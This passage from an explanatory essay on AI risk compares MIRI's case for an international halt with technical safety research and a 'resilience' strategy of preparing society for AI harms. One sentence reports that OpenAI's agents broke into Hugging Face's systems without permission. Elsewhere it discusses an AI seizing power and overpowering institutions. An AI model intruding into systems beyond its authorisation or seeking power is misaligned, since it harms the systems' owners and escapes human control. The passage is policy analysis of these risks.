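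The political half of MIRI's argument is just as uncertain. The size of today's data centres would make a treaty easier to enforce than its researchers expected in 2010, but governments would still have to want one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for campaigning and communications organisations, conclude that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. In their account, people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine, but become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, MIRI needs the help of people who accuse it of distracting from present harms to build public pressure for a treaty.

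Technical research would still be needed during a halt. Governments would need reliable ways to check that nobody was cheating, and somebody would have to use the extra time to work out how to make AI safe. MIRI and technical researchers mostly disagree about what has to come first.

### Preparing society

Others expect that neither technical research nor a halt will be enough. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They want several kinds of defence, "of which alignment is only one part", and say the most neglected is resilience, which means preparing for harm that isn't prevented.

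Zaremba explains the idea with fire. People reduced the harm it does through less flammable building materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes, without making fire itself safe. For AI, this could mean repairing weaknesses in software before attackers find them, or cleaning indoor air so that an engineered disease spreads less. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made an early case for such work, when most proposals focused on how companies develop and release their models. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky apply the idea to critical infrastructure in the United States, which they think is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it.

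Kapoor and colleagues have started a nonprofit, STABL, to do the research they think is missing. They plan to measure particular benefits and harms of AI, study how it disrupts work, and propose reforms to institutions. For example, AI may soon discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years, so they would study how regulators could test drugs more quickly without making them less safe. They also plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

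MIRI and Kapoor and colleagues disagree about whether the pace at which people and organisations change would limit a superintelligence's effects. MIRI expects a superintelligence to overpower any human institution, so that nothing society does afterwards will help. Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to change slowly however clever AI becomes, which leaves time to notice problems and respond. They attribute the opposite belief both to company heads who promise a century of progress in a few years and to critics who think that slowing AI down is the main way to stay safe, though these two groups otherwise disagree.

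There is good evidence that organisations adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) reviewed the use of AI in decisions where mistakes are dangerous and found that practice was decades behind research. Caution was a major reason. A tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

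However, this evidence is about uses that need somebody's permission, as when a hospital decides whether to buy a program. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without permission, and an AI trying to take power would not have to wait for institutions to reform. It would still have to get past their defences, and better computer security would make that harder, so resilience has some value even on MIRI's view of the danger.

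The value of resilience depends on whether people survive the first serious failure. People learned how to control fires in cities from the many times that cities burned down. Resilience is a good investment against cyberattacks, fraud and most engineered diseases, because people learn from each incident how to prepare for the next. The same defences would at best delay a superintelligence that could permanently defeat humanity at its first attempt.

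It is also hard to check whether resilience is the most neglected defence. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* supports the claim, contrasting detailed plans for building and aligning AI with vague ones for preparing society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. But large companies already spend heavily on computer security, and resilience can be defined broadly. Zaremba reports that the OpenAI Foundation is completing more than $130 million in grants for resilience, which it defines to include research on whether AI models are truthful and under human control. That definition covers some of the research that MIRI gave up and that Kapoor's group wants to supplement.
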